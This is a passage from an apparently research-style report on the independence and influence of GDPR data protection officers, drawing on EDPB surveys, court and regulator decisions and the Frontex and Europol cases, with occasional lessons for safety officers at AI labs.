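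A DPO who wants to contest any of this will need evidence. One supervisory authority told the EDPB that it had received no reports of dismissals but had also found no safeguards against them. The EDPB recommends that the organisation and the DPO set out the DPO's duties and working conditions in an "engagement letter", and that DPOs be able to collect evidence of interference. These precautions are sensible, but they help only if someone with the power to act reviews the evidence later.

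This record suggests that a lab will rarely dismiss a safety officer openly for raising an objection. The officer is more likely to lose the post through a reorganisation, a poor appraisal, an expired contract or a settlement. A company policy that bans only retaliation would do little to prevent these. A rule that required an outside body's consent to removal, non-renewal and major changes of duties would cover more of these cases, but nobody has yet shown that such a rule makes officers more willing to object.

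## How common are conflicting duties and instructions from management?

DPOs face conflicting duties much more often than open retaliation. In the median country of the EDPB's 2023 survey, 17% of respondents said their DPO takes part in decisions on processing personal data, which the DPO should check independently. In the median country, 13.8% said their DPO receives instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids. Up to 15 of the 25 authorities saw likely conflicts of interests or other risks to DPOs' independence. Fines for such conflicts are rare and mostly small.

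### The X-FAB Dresden case

The Working Party's guidelines said that a DPO may not hold a post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. The Court of Justice (CJEU) later made this the test for a conflict of interests under Article 38(6) of the GDPR in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). National courts apply the test case by case, because the result depends on the organisation's structure and internal rules.

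FC, the employee in the case, had worked for X-FAB Dresden since 1993. He chaired its works council, the body that German employees elect to represent them to management. In June 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and two sister companies each also appointed him as their DPO, because the group wanted a single data protection standard.

The group saw no problem with this until a regulator objected. In September 2017 Thuringia's state data protection authority told the parent company that FC's two posts might conflict. The company replied that the posts were compatible and cited a 2011 ruling by the Bundesarbeitsgericht. In November the authority declared that FC's appointment had never been valid and that the company had therefore had no DPO since 2015. It threatened to appoint one itself and warned of a possible fine of up to €50,000. A week later the companies removed FC as DPO.

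FC sued to keep the post and won in the first two courts. The Bundesarbeitsgericht then referred the case to the CJEU, which set out the test and left the German court to apply it. The CJEU added that national law may not stop an employer from removing a DPO whose conflict of interests prevents independent work. Mondaq's *ECJ strengthens position of data protection officers*, a commentary for businesses, took the judgment to mean that the two posts were compatible in principle, and suggested that companies could rely on the lower courts' decisions for the time being. Four months later the Bundesarbeitsgericht ruled that they were incompatible, so the test was evidently hard to apply in advance.

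The German court did not treat every overlap as a conflict. Any in-house DPO has to check their own workplace and, to some extent, the results of their own advice. An employer may remove the DPO only if the overlap calls the DPO's independence into question, as it usually does when their other job involves shaping how the organisation processes data.

A works council decides which staff data to request from the employer, which software to use and how long to keep the files, and its chair presents these decisions to the employer. If the council asked for staff health records, FC would explain to the company, as chair, how the council planned to protect them, and would then have to advise the company, as DPO, on whether that protection was good enough. He would also have to monitor workplace agreements that he had helped to negotiate, for example on surveillance technology. The court dismissed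 his claim but left open whether an ordinary member of a works council could be a DPO.

A works council chair is about as independent of management as an employee can be, but FC still failed the test. The test is whether officers review their own decisions, whichever side they are on. FC lost the second post and paid for the lawsuit, even though the companies had given him that post and defended the combination to the regulator.

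### How many DPOs review their own work

The 17% figure may be too high or too low. "Decision-making" on processing could include sitting in a meeting and giving advice, as the guidelines recommend. But employers gave most of the answers and may have understated the problem. Other answers suggest that many DPOs have real authority over processing. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said that the DPO belonged to the highest level of management. In surveys answered by DPOs, an average of 18.9% said they also had a management role, compared with 8.1% in surveys answered by organisations, though these were again largely in different countries.

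Impact assessments are a more common source of conflict. In the median country, 32.9% of respondents said that the DPO drafts and carries out these assessments, although that is the controller's job. A DPO who wrote an assessment can hardly give an independent opinion on whether its conclusion is lawful. The EDPB accepts that DPOs may be heavily involved in the drafting, as long as they remain independent enough to evaluate the result.

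An average of 20.4% of respondents also said that the DPO was responsible for the lawfulness of the processing, although the GDPR gives that responsibility to the controller. Three authorities complained that organisations were burdening DPOs with the controller's duties. Organisations probably often do this for convenience, since the DPO may be the only person there who knows how to do an impact assessment. The EDPB also links the problem to scarce resources, because an organisation that spends too little on data protection may give the DPO other people's tasks.

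External DPOs can have conflicts too. One authority found law firms that served as a client's DPO and also represented the client in data protection court cases. Another found a DPO who worked for both a controller and the processor that handled its data, even though the controller has to monitor the processor.

These percentages overlap because the same DPO may draft impact assessments, sit on the board and take part in decisions, so the survey gives no total for DPOs with a conflict. It also can't show how many arrangements are unlawful, since that depends on the details of each post.

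### Instructions

The share of respondents who said that their DPO receives instructions ranged from zero in four of the 24 sets of results to 35.3% in the highest. It was above 20% in eight countries. The EDPB called this "very concerning".

An organisation that answers "yes" to this question admits a breach. Some respondents probably didn't know the rule, and one authority reported a poor understanding of the DPO's role as an independent adviser. Others may have been thinking of harmless requests, such as a deadline for staff training. The questionnaire didn't distinguish these from orders to approve a project or drop an inquiry, so the figure can't show how often managers dictate a DPO's conclusions.

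It is also hard to say where ordinary management ends. Ms C allegedly broke a rule that she needed a manager's approval to approach a team. An employer can present such a rule as normal staff discipline, but it also lets the manager delay or block an inquiry. One authority also found a contract that treated an external DPO as a data processor. Processors work on the controller's instructions, so the contract conflicted with the independence that the GDPR requires.

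Instructions may also help explain why so few organisations report punishing their DPOs. A manager who can tell the DPO what to do has little need to punish them afterwards. But the published survey results don't show whether the organisations that gave instructions were also the ones with no retaliation.

### Fines for conflicts of interest

In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined Proximus, the country's largest telecoms operator, in a case that shows how a regulator reasons about such conflicts. The published decision, *Décision quant au fond 18/2020* (Autorité de protection des données, 2020), does not name the company, but *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (Ronco, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020) identifies it as Proximus.

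The investigation started with a data leak. Proximus had invited self-employed customers to switch to electronic invoices, but sent some of the invitations, and later some invoices, to the wrong email addresses. While looking into how the company dealt with leaks, the inspectors objected that its DPO was also its director of audit, risk and compliance.

Proximus argued that these three departments only gave advice and made no decisions about processing data. The Belgian authority replied that a department can be independent of the rest of the company without its head being independent of the department. Whoever runs a department decides why and how it uses personal data, so no independent DPO was checking how these three used it. The authority also saw a problem with confidentiality, because staff should be able to speak to the DPO in confidence, and an internal audit may uncover something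 that gets an employee dismissed.

The authority found no intent but considered the failing serious. Official guidance had been available since 2016, Proximus held data on millions of people, and the conflict had lasted from May 2018 until at least the hearing in February 2020. The authority fined Proximus €50,000 and gave it three months to end the conflict. Proximus's 2019 turnover was €3.9 billion, so the fine equalled about seven minutes of revenue. The legal maximum, 2% of turnover, would have been almost €78 million.

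A second Belgian case, the Autorité de protection des données' *Décision quant au fond 141/2021* (2021), concerned a bank whose DPO also headed operational risk, information risk and a special investigations unit. The bank argued that these units belonged to its "second line", which monitors the business units but does not run their operations. The authority checked this against the bank's register of processing, which listed many types of personal data that the second line used. To do their checks, the three units decided what data the business units had to hand over, and so helped to determine the purposes and means of processing. The authority had planned a fine of €100,000 but reduced it to €75,000 because it found no harm to customers and no relevant earlier breaches.

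This bank adopted a policy on its DPO in October 2020 in response to the Proximus fine, but the conflict continued until a full-time DPO started work in July 2021, after the inspectors had reported on the bank itself. The fine against another company was apparently not enough to make the bank change its DPO.

The Berlin authority imposed a much larger fine of €525,000 on an e-commerce group, according to ComplyCloud's *Berlin e-commerce group fined for DPO conflict of interest*. The DPO was also managing director of two group companies that handled customer service and orders for it, and so had to monitor companies that he or she ran. The authority considered the group's high turnover when it set the amount. By contrast, Austria's fine for a conflict of interests in 2024 was €5,000.

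Regulators often come across these conflicts while investigating something else. The Proximus case began with misdirected emails, and the bank's case began with its failure to put accents on customers' names. The Dutch authority told the EDPB that the DPO's position had mostly been an aggravating circumstance or a secondary finding in its cases. The EDPB's overview of earlier enforcement mentions eight Belgian and eleven Italian decisions about DPOs, only some of which concern conflicts. If 5% of the more than 700,000 organisations with a registered DPO had an unlawful conflict, there would be more than 35,000 cases. A company that gives its DPO a conflicting job therefore runs little risk of a fine unless something else draws the regulator's attention.

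### Should the officer have another role?

Some organisations combine roles because they can't fill a full-time post, but combining them also has advantages. An officer who works close to the decisions hears about plans earlier, understands them better and is more likely to have the trust of the people in charge. This could matter a lot, since many DPOs don't always get the information they need. Poland's data protection authority has fined an organisation partly for failing to involve its DPO in its processing operations.

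The Proximus decision gives this argument some support. The company's official procedure for assessing the risks of a data leak required only that the DPO be told the outcome. The Autorité de protection des données rejected Proximus's claim that the law required no more, because that would strip the role of its substance. But it accepted that in practice the DPO analysed the risks independently and gave advice before the business units made the final decision, so it cleared Proximus of failing to involve the DPO. A director of audit, risk and compliance is probably harder to ignore than a junior lawyer, although the authority did not say that rank made the difference.

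FC's second post also came with powers that a DPO lacks. A German works council has a legal right to timely and full information from the employer, and management needs the council's consent for some measures. A DPO who chairs the council could, as chair, find out about a new system for monitoring staff and perhaps stop it.

The main objection is that an officer can be involved in a decision without being responsible for it, which is the purpose of the GDPR's duty of early involvement. An officer who attends project meetings but isn't responsible for the project gets most of the information and has no decision of their own to defend. A second role can also stop employees from reporting problems. They may tell a DPO about a colleague's shortcut but keep quiet if the DPO also runs internal audit.

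There is little direct evidence on whether conflicts make a DPO's advice worse. The EDPB did not compare DPOs with and without conflicting duties. In the bank's case, the authority found no harm to customers, though it noted that the bank had not proved there was none. At Proximus, inspectors noticed that for a year the company had consistently rated the risk from its reported leaks as low or negligible. But the business units made those ratings, and the authority found no breach in how they did so. The case against dual roles therefore rests mainly on the argument that DPOs may not review their own decisions impartially.

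Strict separation also limits who can serve as DPO. Almost every department uses some personal data, so the Belgian reasoning would rule out nearly any head of department. An organisation must then choose a more junior employee, an outsider or a senior person with no department to run. A large company can afford the last option, which looks clearly best. In a small company, a DPO with a second job may be the only one who knows what the company is doing, so it makes more sense to have someone else review the few decisions the DPO took part in.

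A safety officer who also builds models or runs a product would fail the X-FAB test, even if the role were called "advisory", because they would be reviewing their own decisions. The test would not cover a large equity stake, which gives the officer a personal reason to approve a profitable launch, because Article 38(6) covers only tasks and duties. A lab that copied the DPO rules would need a separate limit on shareholdings, and someone outside management to check that it followed both the rules and the limit.

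## How often does the officer's advice change a decision?

Most organisations say they usually follow their DPO's advice, and most DPOs agree. When the EDPB asked in 2023 how well organisations follow their DPO's opinions, an average of 91% of organisations and 85% of DPOs answered "very well" or "good". These ratings cover all the advice a DPO gives, most of which is probably routine, so they don't measure how often a DPO stops or reshapes a project that management wants. Other evidence suggests this is much rarer.

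### Consultation

In the median country, 22.5% of respondents to the EDPB's survey said their organisation always involves the DPO in data protection issues, as the GDPR requires. The median was 28.0% for "75–99% of the time" and 14.0% for "50–74%". Five supervisory authorities were concerned that organisations consult their DPOs too little.

These percentages are rough because the questionnaire didn't define what counts as handling or solving a data protection issue. The EDPB points out that an answer of 100% could be a bad sign if the respondent counted decisions that a DPO should not make.

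Questions about particular tasks are easier to interpret. An average of 85.2% of respondents said that advising on impact assessments was among their DPO's tasks, although the law obliges the controller to seek the DPO's advice on every one. Some of the other respondents may never have needed an assessment. But an earlier EDPB investigation of public bodies that use cloud services found that in most cases the DPO was not closely involved in the impact assessment. Early advice is especially valuable before a move to a cloud provider, because the move is expensive to reverse.

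Many organisations have rules that require them to consult their DPO, but far fewer always do so. In the CEDPO survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 89% of DPOs said their organisation's policies or processes required it to consult them, but only 15% said it always did. Nearly a third said it involved them between half and three-quarters of the time. The EDPS found the same pattern in the EU institutions, where 42 of 69 DPOs said internal processes required consultation whenever personal data were at stake, but only 12 said it always happened.

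Belgium had one of the worst results. In its chapter of the EDPB's national reports, 57% of respondents said the rules required consulting the DPO in all relevant processes, yet 38% said the organisation consulted the DPO less than half the time. Such a rule depends on project teams to recognise a data protection issue and raise it, and a team that expects an objection has a reason not to raise it.

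### Access to top management

On average, 44.5% of respondents told the EDPB that top management expected one or two reports a year from their DPO. A further 16.9% said nobody expected reports, and 2.9% said management expected reports but received none. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said nobody expected reports. Three authorities found DPOs who had to report to lower levels of management, and one saw organisation charts in which only a dotted line connected the DPO to top management.

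An annual report keeps the board informed, but it's of little use against a project that will launch before the next report is due. In a dispute, it matters more whether the DPO can reach top management at short notice. In a survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 82% of respondents could freely contact the board or senior management, and 68% could take a dissenting opinion straight to the highest level. But 26% had to clear a dissenting opinion with their direct manager first, and in France and Spain the figure was 40%. That manager can delay or soften the objection, and may be responsible for the project.

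DPOs in the EU institutions have better access to top management than most. According to the EDPS, 51 of the 69 submitted a written report to the board or highest management, and 27 reported at least three times a year. Across Europe, the median share of respondents with a written report to the board was 43.0%. The EDPB prefers written reports because an oral briefing leaves less of a record. Written reports also make it harder for a board to deny later that it knew about a problem.

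### How often organisations follow the advice

The answers depend partly on who gives them. The table shows averages from the EDPB's survey, some of which add together separate answer categories.

| Average share of respondents | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation always consults the DPO | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| Consults the DPO at least 75% of the time | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |
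| Follows them "very well" or "good" | 91.4% | 85.1% |
| "Intermediate", "poorly" or "very poorly" | 4.7% | 9.7% |

Organisations were considerably more likely than DPOs to give themselves the top mark, and DPOs were about twice as likely to choose "intermediate" or worse. As with access to information, part of the gap may reflect differences between countries, but such a gap is to be expected when organisations grade themselves. The true gap may be larger, since some organisations probably had their DPO fill in the form.

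Slightly over half of both the DPOs and the managers said that the organisation consulted the DPO at least 75% of the time, and the groups differed mainly on whether it *always* did. A DPO is more likely to remember a project that went ahead without their advice than a manager, who may never have noticed that nobody consulted the DPO.

Even the DPOs' answers are favourable, however, and the main difficulty is that they cover routine and important advice together. Three-quarters of the DPOs in the CEDPO survey received 20 or fewer internal queries a month. A DPO who answers 15 a month answers 180 a year. Most will be about matters such as the wording of a privacy notice or how long to keep job applications, and managers have little reason to resist the answer. If five concern projects on which a lot of money depends, and management overrides the DPO on all five but follows the rest of the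 advice, the organisation has still followed 97% of it, and both sides could honestly answer "very well".

DPOs can also raise their own success rate by objecting less. A DPO who keeps losing the same argument may stop making it, or may propose a small safeguard that the project team will accept. But the figures leave out some of a DPO's influence. A team may drop a plan because it expects the DPO to object, and no survey would record that as advice followed. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

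Results from other surveys of DPOs vary widely. In Belgium, 27% of respondents rated their organisation's record on following advice as intermediate, poor or very poor, almost three times the average for DPO surveys. In the CEDPO survey, which guaranteed anonymity, 59% answered "yes, sometimes" when asked whether their organisation followed their advice.

### The case that DPOs have real influence

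Ten authorities told the EDPB that their results from the 2023 DPO survey were positive or satisfactory overall, while four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient. The authorities for Ireland, Latvia, Malta and the EU institutions reported that organisations generally follow their DPO's advice. The EDPB took this to mean that most DPOs "seem to have a real impact in their organisations".

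The EU institutions provide the best evidence for this view, because the DPOs answered for themselves and most of them were experienced. Of the 69 DPOs, 35 told the EDPS that their institution followed their opinions "very well" and 26 chose "good". Six chose "intermediate", two didn't know, and nobody chose "poorly" or "very poorly". The EDPS called the DPOs' involvement "very satisfactory", and its press release reported "a high level of awareness and compliance" with their advice (EDPS, 2024).

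These DPOs also have the strongest protection against dismissal of any discussed so far, so their results fit the theory that protection makes advice more effective. But there are other explanations. EU institutions don't sell anything, and many handle personal data mainly for staff matters and contracts, so their DPOs may have fewer serious conflicts with management. The EDPS also published a list of the institutions that replied, and a DPO may hesitate to tell the regulator that their employer ignores advice.

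The Austrian authority was equally positive about the eleven banks it examined. It wrote in the EDPB's national reports that the banks regularly involve their DPOs in relevant decisions, and that management appears to listen to their advice and take their reports seriously. These findings are based only on the banks' own answers. Still, it's plausible that a DPO has more influence in a bank than in a hotel or a small town hall, because banks are used to compliance officers and to regulators who can punish them.

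Interviews with DPOs at listed multinationals for Alves's master's dissertation, *The Impact of the Data Protection Officer* (2019), also suggested that they had real influence at board level. The interviews took place about a year after the GDPR took effect, and Alves acknowledged that some answers were "politically correct".

The favourable verdicts deserve some weight, because the regulators had no obvious reason to flatter the organisations they supervise. But most of these verdicts cover awareness of the DPO rules and general compliance with them, including training and published contact details. The Dutch authority found awareness far above average, but attributed this to having invited only registered DPOs to reply. The Portuguese authority found reasonable awareness but a significant deficit in compliance. The EDPB was less positive about influence than about the survey as a whole.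 It concluded from the answers on consultation, uptake and documentation that controllers were "failing to take full advantage of their data protection experts".

### Written reasons for an override

According to the EDPB, a median of 34.6% of respondents said their organisation always writes down its reasons for overriding the DPO, as the Working Party recommends, and 18.2% said it does so most of the time. A median of 21.4% didn't know or preferred not to answer. Gaullier and colleagues found a worse result among DPOs, 39% of whom said their organisation rarely or never documents its reasons.

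The EU institutions again did better. Of their 69 DPOs, 21 said their institution always documents its reasons for overriding them, 26 said it does so most of the time, and 11 didn't know. The EDPS gave respondents no option to say that their institution had never overridden them, so some of the 11 may have had no case to report. The same could be true of many "don't know" answers in the wider survey.

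Much of a DPO's leverage depends on documentation. An objection counts for more if a regulator could later read it next to management's reply. A manager who has to sign a written reason for overriding the DPO may think harder about whether it is good enough. Without a record, it's difficult to show afterwards that the organisation knew about the problem.

Missing records also make it impossible to count how often management rejects the DPO's advice. If every organisation kept records, a supervisory authority could ask for the number of rejections in the past year and the projects involved. The survey instead collected general impressions of how well organisations follow the advice.

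### Assessments with a predetermined result

A DPO's advice should matter most in an impact assessment, which ends in a conclusion about whether to proceed. But in noyb's July 2025 survey, *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation*, 82% of data protection professionals working at controllers said that current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. noyb concludes that the assessments don't stop overly risky processing and serve to legitimise what the controller wants to do.

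The survey has clear weaknesses. noyb again recruited respondents through its own channels, and its analysis covers 510 of the 1,190 people who replied, after excluding those who skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies weren't subject to the GDPR. Respondents' estimates of their workload added up to far more hours than a working week. noyb's interpretation also goes further than the answers support. Everyone may expect an assessment to approve a project because the team talked to its DPO early and built in the right safeguards, in which case the advice worked.

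Even so, 82% is a high figure, and it comes from people who take part in these assessments or see the results. It is also consistent with the finding that organisations usually follow advice, because an organisation can accept every safeguard its DPO proposes, such as shorter storage periods or tighter access to files, and never seriously consider cancelling the project. Together, the two results most likely mean that DPOs often influence how an organisation carries out a project but seldom whether it goes ahead. No survey has tested this directly, since none asked DPOs how many projects their organisation had abandoned or postponed on their advice.

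### Pressure, and what moves management

In noyb's 2023 survey, 46.9% of respondents reported pressure from sales and marketing to limit compliance, and 32.2% reported it from top management. Given how noyb finds its respondents, the true shares may be lower. But the ranking makes sense, because sales and marketing departments usually gain most directly from using more personal data. Pressure therefore often comes from colleagues who can't dismiss the DPO, while the protections in Article 38 mainly restrict the employer.

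The CEDPO survey, which recruited DPOs through different channels, also found considerable pressure. Only 33% said they had never experienced a situation that compromised their independence. Gaullier and colleagues report that 41% had experienced at least one of several specific problems, including fear for their job (20%), fear of a reaction or sanction from management (18%), instructions on how to handle a case, and threats. When describing difficult experiences, 41% also listed managers who set a bad example on GDPR compliance.

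DPOs can report such pressure to the supervisory authority. If someone compromised their independence, 48% would do so and 50% would not. Managers who know their DPO well can probably guess which he or she would do, so the access to the supervisory authority that the GDPR provides does little to strengthen the advice of DPOs who would not use it.

noyb also asked what would persuade decision makers to comply. A fine on their own company came first, chosen by 67.4%, and 61% chose an order to comply. Only 23% chose guidelines from the EDPB. These are the respondents' judgements and not measured effects, and noyb campaigns for more fines. The result is still informative about DPOs, because their advice has more in common with guidelines than with an order. It explains what the law requires, and management can decide to take the risk. The order is interesting because it scored almost as high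 as the fine, although it carries no financial penalty in itself. This suggests that decision makers respond to compulsion as well as to cost.

If this is right, a DPO's influence depends heavily on how likely the regulator is to act. "The authority fined a competitor for this last year" is a stronger argument than "the guidelines advise against this". DPOs seem to agree. Asked in the CEDPO survey how to improve their protection, 40% favoured action by the authorities towards employers, slightly more than the 36% who favoured specific legal protection or protected-employee status.

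German DPOs were the most satisfied with their existing protection. 39% considered the GDPR's protection sufficient, against 22% of the whole sample, and they were less interested in most of the proposed reforms. Germany's stricter law on dismissal may explain this, but so may its much longer experience with the role. DPOs who feel safe may still have little influence, and the published results don't show whether German managers follow their advice more often.

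### Effects on privacy itself

All of these surveys rely on opinions about the DPO's influence. A better test would measure what organisations do with personal data. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed empirical research on EU data protection law from 1995 to March 2022 and found it widely scattered. It also criticised the statistics in official evaluations as typically partial or based on perceptions, which is also true of the DPO surveys.

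Access to good advice doesn't guarantee a compliant product. *From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study by Horstmann and colleagues in which 30 professional developers were given explicit prompts about privacy and access to a privacy expert. Most of their solutions still failed to comply with the GDPR. A DPO might do better, because an expert in a laboratory has no standing in the company and no time to build trust. The same paper cites Klymenko and colleagues, who interviewed 16 privacy professionals and found that companies need people with both legal and technical knowledge to turn vague legal requirements into engineering tasks. A DPO with only legal training may therefore persuade a company to accept advice and still see little change in the software.

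Ayalon and colleagues surveyed 156 developers in the United States in mid-2020. Developers who thought the GDPR important tended to work in organisations with a stronger "privacy climate", meaning that staff believed management cared about privacy and expected them to protect it. A stronger climate was associated with more favourable attitudes to privacy, which were in turn associated with more frequent use of privacy safeguards. The GDPR's perceived importance was also directly linked to the use of safeguards. Ayalon and colleagues also cite a survey by Prybylo and colleagues of 362 members of software teams in 23 countries, which found that an organisation's culture influenced privacy practices more than the region's regulation did.

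These findings suggest that a DPO achieves more where management already supports the work, but they don't show how much of that support the DPO creates. The survey of 156 developers can't establish cause because it was done only once and relied on the developers' own accounts. It also didn't measure whether their employers had a DPO.

A simple comparison of organisations with and without a DPO would be more direct but misleading, because counting reported breaches could make DPOs look harmful. The law requires a DPO where processing is riskier, so organisations that have one may suffer more breaches for that reason alone. A good DPO may also discover and report breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed.

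Researchers could avoid the first problem by using Germany's 20-person threshold for appointing a DPO. They could compare companies just above and just below it, using inspections or test requests for personal data instead of the companies' own reports. If the ministry's draft bill becomes law, they could also observe what changes when companies drop their DPOs from 2028. Such a study would mostly cover small firms with routine processing, so its results would apply less to large technology companies.

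This record suggests that managers at a frontier lab will accept most of a safety officer's advice about tests, safeguards and documentation, but will much less often cancel or postpone a deployment they want on the officer's advice. They will probably take the officer's objections more seriously if an outside body can order the lab to stop, and if the lab has to record its reasons each time it overrides the officer. A lab's statement that it follows nearly all of its safety officer's advice would mean little without a list of the advice it did not follow.

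## What happened when officers objected to major projects?

The two best-documented disputes took place at Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency. The DPO's written objection did not stop the project in either case. Frontex suspended its plans only after the EDPS criticised them, and Europol was still fixing its system years after its DPO warned about it. At Twitter, the DPO's resignation led the Irish regulator to get involved within days, but it is unclear whether he had objected to a particular project.

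### Frontex

Frontex helps member states guard the EU's external borders. In 2016 it started a programme called PeDRA (Processing of Personal Data for Risk Analysis). Frontex officers interview people who have crossed the border without permission and pass on to Europol what they hear about suspected smugglers, traffickers and terrorists. According to BIRN, a network of investigative journalists, Frontex gave Europol the data of 11,254 people through PeDRA between 2016 and 2021.

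In December 2019, a new regulation widened Frontex's role and required its management board, which represents the member states and the European Commission, to adopt rules on personal data. The DPO, Nayra Perez, had already drafted such rules under the older law. Her update progressed slowly, and she recalled in Frontex's *Opinion of the Data Protection Officer* (2021) that she had repeatedly told managers about the "staggering lack of resources" in her office.

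In April 2021 Frontex's executive director, Fabrice Leggeri, gave the drafting to the business units, with the legal unit in charge and the DPO as an adviser. This avoided a conflict of interest, but the agency gave her little chance to advise. Nobody told her about the first internal meeting, in May. She learned about the plan for a project board to handle the drafting on the day in June when Leggeri was due to approve it.

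The legal unit circulated a draft on 1 October. Perez replied on 7 October with a 12-page opinion. The project board met the next day, discussed the feedback with the business units and agreed a final draft. This timetable comes from Frontex's *Invitation to make a decision by written procedure* (2021), which later put the rules to a vote.

Her most serious objections concerned how much data Frontex could collect and share. She thought one clause gave Frontex "carte blanche" to send data to Europol in bulk, although the law required a case-by-case assessment. She doubted that Frontex needed to know anyone's sexual orientation to identify a suspect. She also wanted a ban on processing data about children who were victims or witnesses of crime.

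She also objected to the procedure. "When the DPO issues an opinion, such advice cannot be overruled or amended," she wrote. She added that the controller may still disregard the opinion, but only at the end of the process and with full information. Frontex was instead letting the business units negotiate her advice away before it reached top management, which was entitled to reject it. Top management would then never have to deliberately override her.

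Perez gave her second opinion on 16 November, the day before the board met. Frontex's second *Opinion of the Data Protection Officer* (2021) puts the number of her October recommendations at "close to hundred" and says the agency accepted roughly half. BIRN counted more than a hundred and reported that Frontex had largely ignored her. Both accounts may be fair, because the recommendations varied so much in importance. Some concerned only the title of an article. A few would have loosened the rules. For example, she thought the draft demanded too much evidence before Frontex could treat someone as a suspect, and that this would reduce the data it took in.

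Her main concerns remained. She warned of "a serious risk of function creep", meaning that Frontex would gradually use the data for police work outside its mandate. She advised the agency to consult the EDPS before adopting the rules, so that it would not have to amend them soon afterwards.

According to the minutes of the board meeting, released by Frontex (2021), the manager in charge of the drafting admitted consulting the DPO twice "with a very short notice". He added that her latest opinion had come too late for the agency to take it into account. Denmark wanted more time, partly because the draft did not yet reflect that opinion, and the Netherlands agreed. The European Commission's representative called the text "more than mature for adoption" and pointed out that consulting the EDPS was not mandatory. Yet Commission staff had earlier advised Frontex by email to consider consulting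 the EDPS, and to be very careful because Frontex is not a law enforcement agency.

The Commission had reason to hurry because the regulation was almost two years old and Frontex could not fully use its new powers without the rules. An email obtained by BIRN shows that the Commission thought it would have been good to consult the EDPS, but that it was more important at that point to adopt the first decisions.

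A second set of rules, covering the agency's other uses of personal data, went through even faster. Perez received the text on 26 November with a deadline of 3 December. She concluded in a third *Opinion of the Data Protection Officer* (2021) that the text was "not yet mature" enough to go to the board. The board adopted both sets on 21 December. Board members had ten days to object to the rules on suspects and could not propose amendments. Their invitation to vote listed the dates of Perez's two opinions on those rules but not what she had said.

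### What the regulator changed at Frontex

Frontex sent the EDPS the second set of rules on 31 January 2022, almost six weeks after adopting them. The EDPS asked to see the DPO's opinion, received it on 8 February, and published two critical opinions of its own on 7 June, one on each set.

Some of its criticisms matched hers. Like Perez, the EDPS (2022) objected that the second set had no provisions for EUROSUR, the system through which Frontex and member states share border surveillance. It also found that, without further clarification, Frontex had no legal basis for processing sensitive data such as religion and health. But Perez wanted to remove the list of data that Frontex could collect in its operations, so that the agency could adapt it more easily, while the EDPS wanted the list to be exhaustive. Frontex could therefore have followed all her advice and still not satisfied the regulator.

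Frontex suspended the rules in July 2022 and stopped work on expanding PeDRA. Wiewiórowski (2022), the head of the EDPS, told the European Parliament in *Exchange of personal data between Frontex and Europol* that an inspection in October had confirmed this.

The EDPS's opinions were probably not the only reason Frontex withdrew the rules. BIRN published its investigation in the same month, and Statewatch, a civil liberties group that published many of the documents, says the withdrawal came after that. Leggeri had also resigned in April over a separate investigation into illegal pushbacks of migrants, and the new managers had less reason to defend his plan.

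Frontex first told BIRN that the DPO had played "an active, pivotal role" and that it had respected her position as an adviser. Shortly before publication it conceded that it could have involved her more closely and made her chair of the drafting board. It also said she would now redraft the rules, which gave her more influence but meant she would have to review her own work.

In January 2023 Frontex asked the EDPS whether it could process data on "associates" and "contacts" of suspects, although the EDPS had already told it to remove "associates". The EDPS (2023) refused both. Vasques reports in *Frontex Illegally Processing Migrants’ Data, EU Watchdog Says* that the EDPS wrote to Frontex in August that the redrafted rules still did not make clear which data the agency could collect and for what purpose. A Frontex spokesperson replied that the agency was in "ongoing dialogue" with the EDPS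 and committed to following data protection law.

The regulator had a faster effect on the data Frontex was already sending to Europol. The EDPS's *Audit Report on the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex)* (May 2023) made 36 findings and 32 recommendations. It found that Frontex automatically sent Europol its interview reports without the legally required check on whether Europol strictly needed them. It also found weaknesses in how Frontex consulted its DPO when developing software.

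*EU data authority launches probe into Frontex migrant interview breaches* (AP, 2023) reports that Frontex said the interviews were voluntary and anonymous. The auditors had disputed both points, because the people interviewed were in detention or had limited freedom of movement, and some reports contained enough detail to identify them.

Five days after the EDPS adopted the report, Frontex stopped sharing the data. By January 2025 it had sent Europol data on suspects only once more, after a specific assessment of that case. The EDPS (2025) found a severe breach but issued only a reprimand, because Frontex had stopped quickly.

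The regulator was late, however. It had examined PeDRA in 2016 and closed the case after Frontex carried out its recommendations. Perez's October 2021 warning about bulk transfers concerned a clause in the new rules, but it raised the same legal problem that the audit found in existing practice a year and a half later.

### Europol

Daniel Drewer has been Europol's DPO since 2010, according to EIPA's *Daniel Drewer*. In early 2019 he sent the agency's three deputy directors a five-page note about the Computer Forensic Network, a system set up in 2012 to receive and filter digital evidence. The German newsroom CORRECTIV obtained the note through a freedom of information request and published its findings with two partners in May 2026. CORRECTIV's *They protect the law while breaking it* also draws on leaked emails and anonymous interviews with former officials.

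Drewer reported that 99% of Europol's operational data was in this system, without basic safeguards for data protection or security. Analysts could search and reuse data that Europol had no right to keep, including data about people not suspected of any crime. Computer Weekly's *They protect the law while breaking it*, from the same investigation, mentions a preliminary report by Drewer that was based only on a sample. But the 99% figure is consistent with the amount of data stored. The network held at least 2,000 terabytes, almost 420 times as much as Europol's main database and more than 99% of the two combined.

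The system had grown after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when national police forces sent Europol huge volumes of phone records, police reports and travel data. It was therefore already essential to Europol's work when Drewer wrote his note. CORRECTIV mentions no earlier warning from him.

He argued that the system broke the law. He also warned that if Europol did nothing, the regulator might ban the system, which could amount to almost "a complete shutdown of operational business", and member states would lose trust in the agency.

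Management responded with a security assessment by a Europol task force. The assessment found that the network lacked baseline controls and that Europol would have to abandon it in its existing form. On 1 April 2019 the executive director, Catherine De Bolle, informed the EDPS. She had been in office for less than a year, so the problem had mostly developed under her predecessor.

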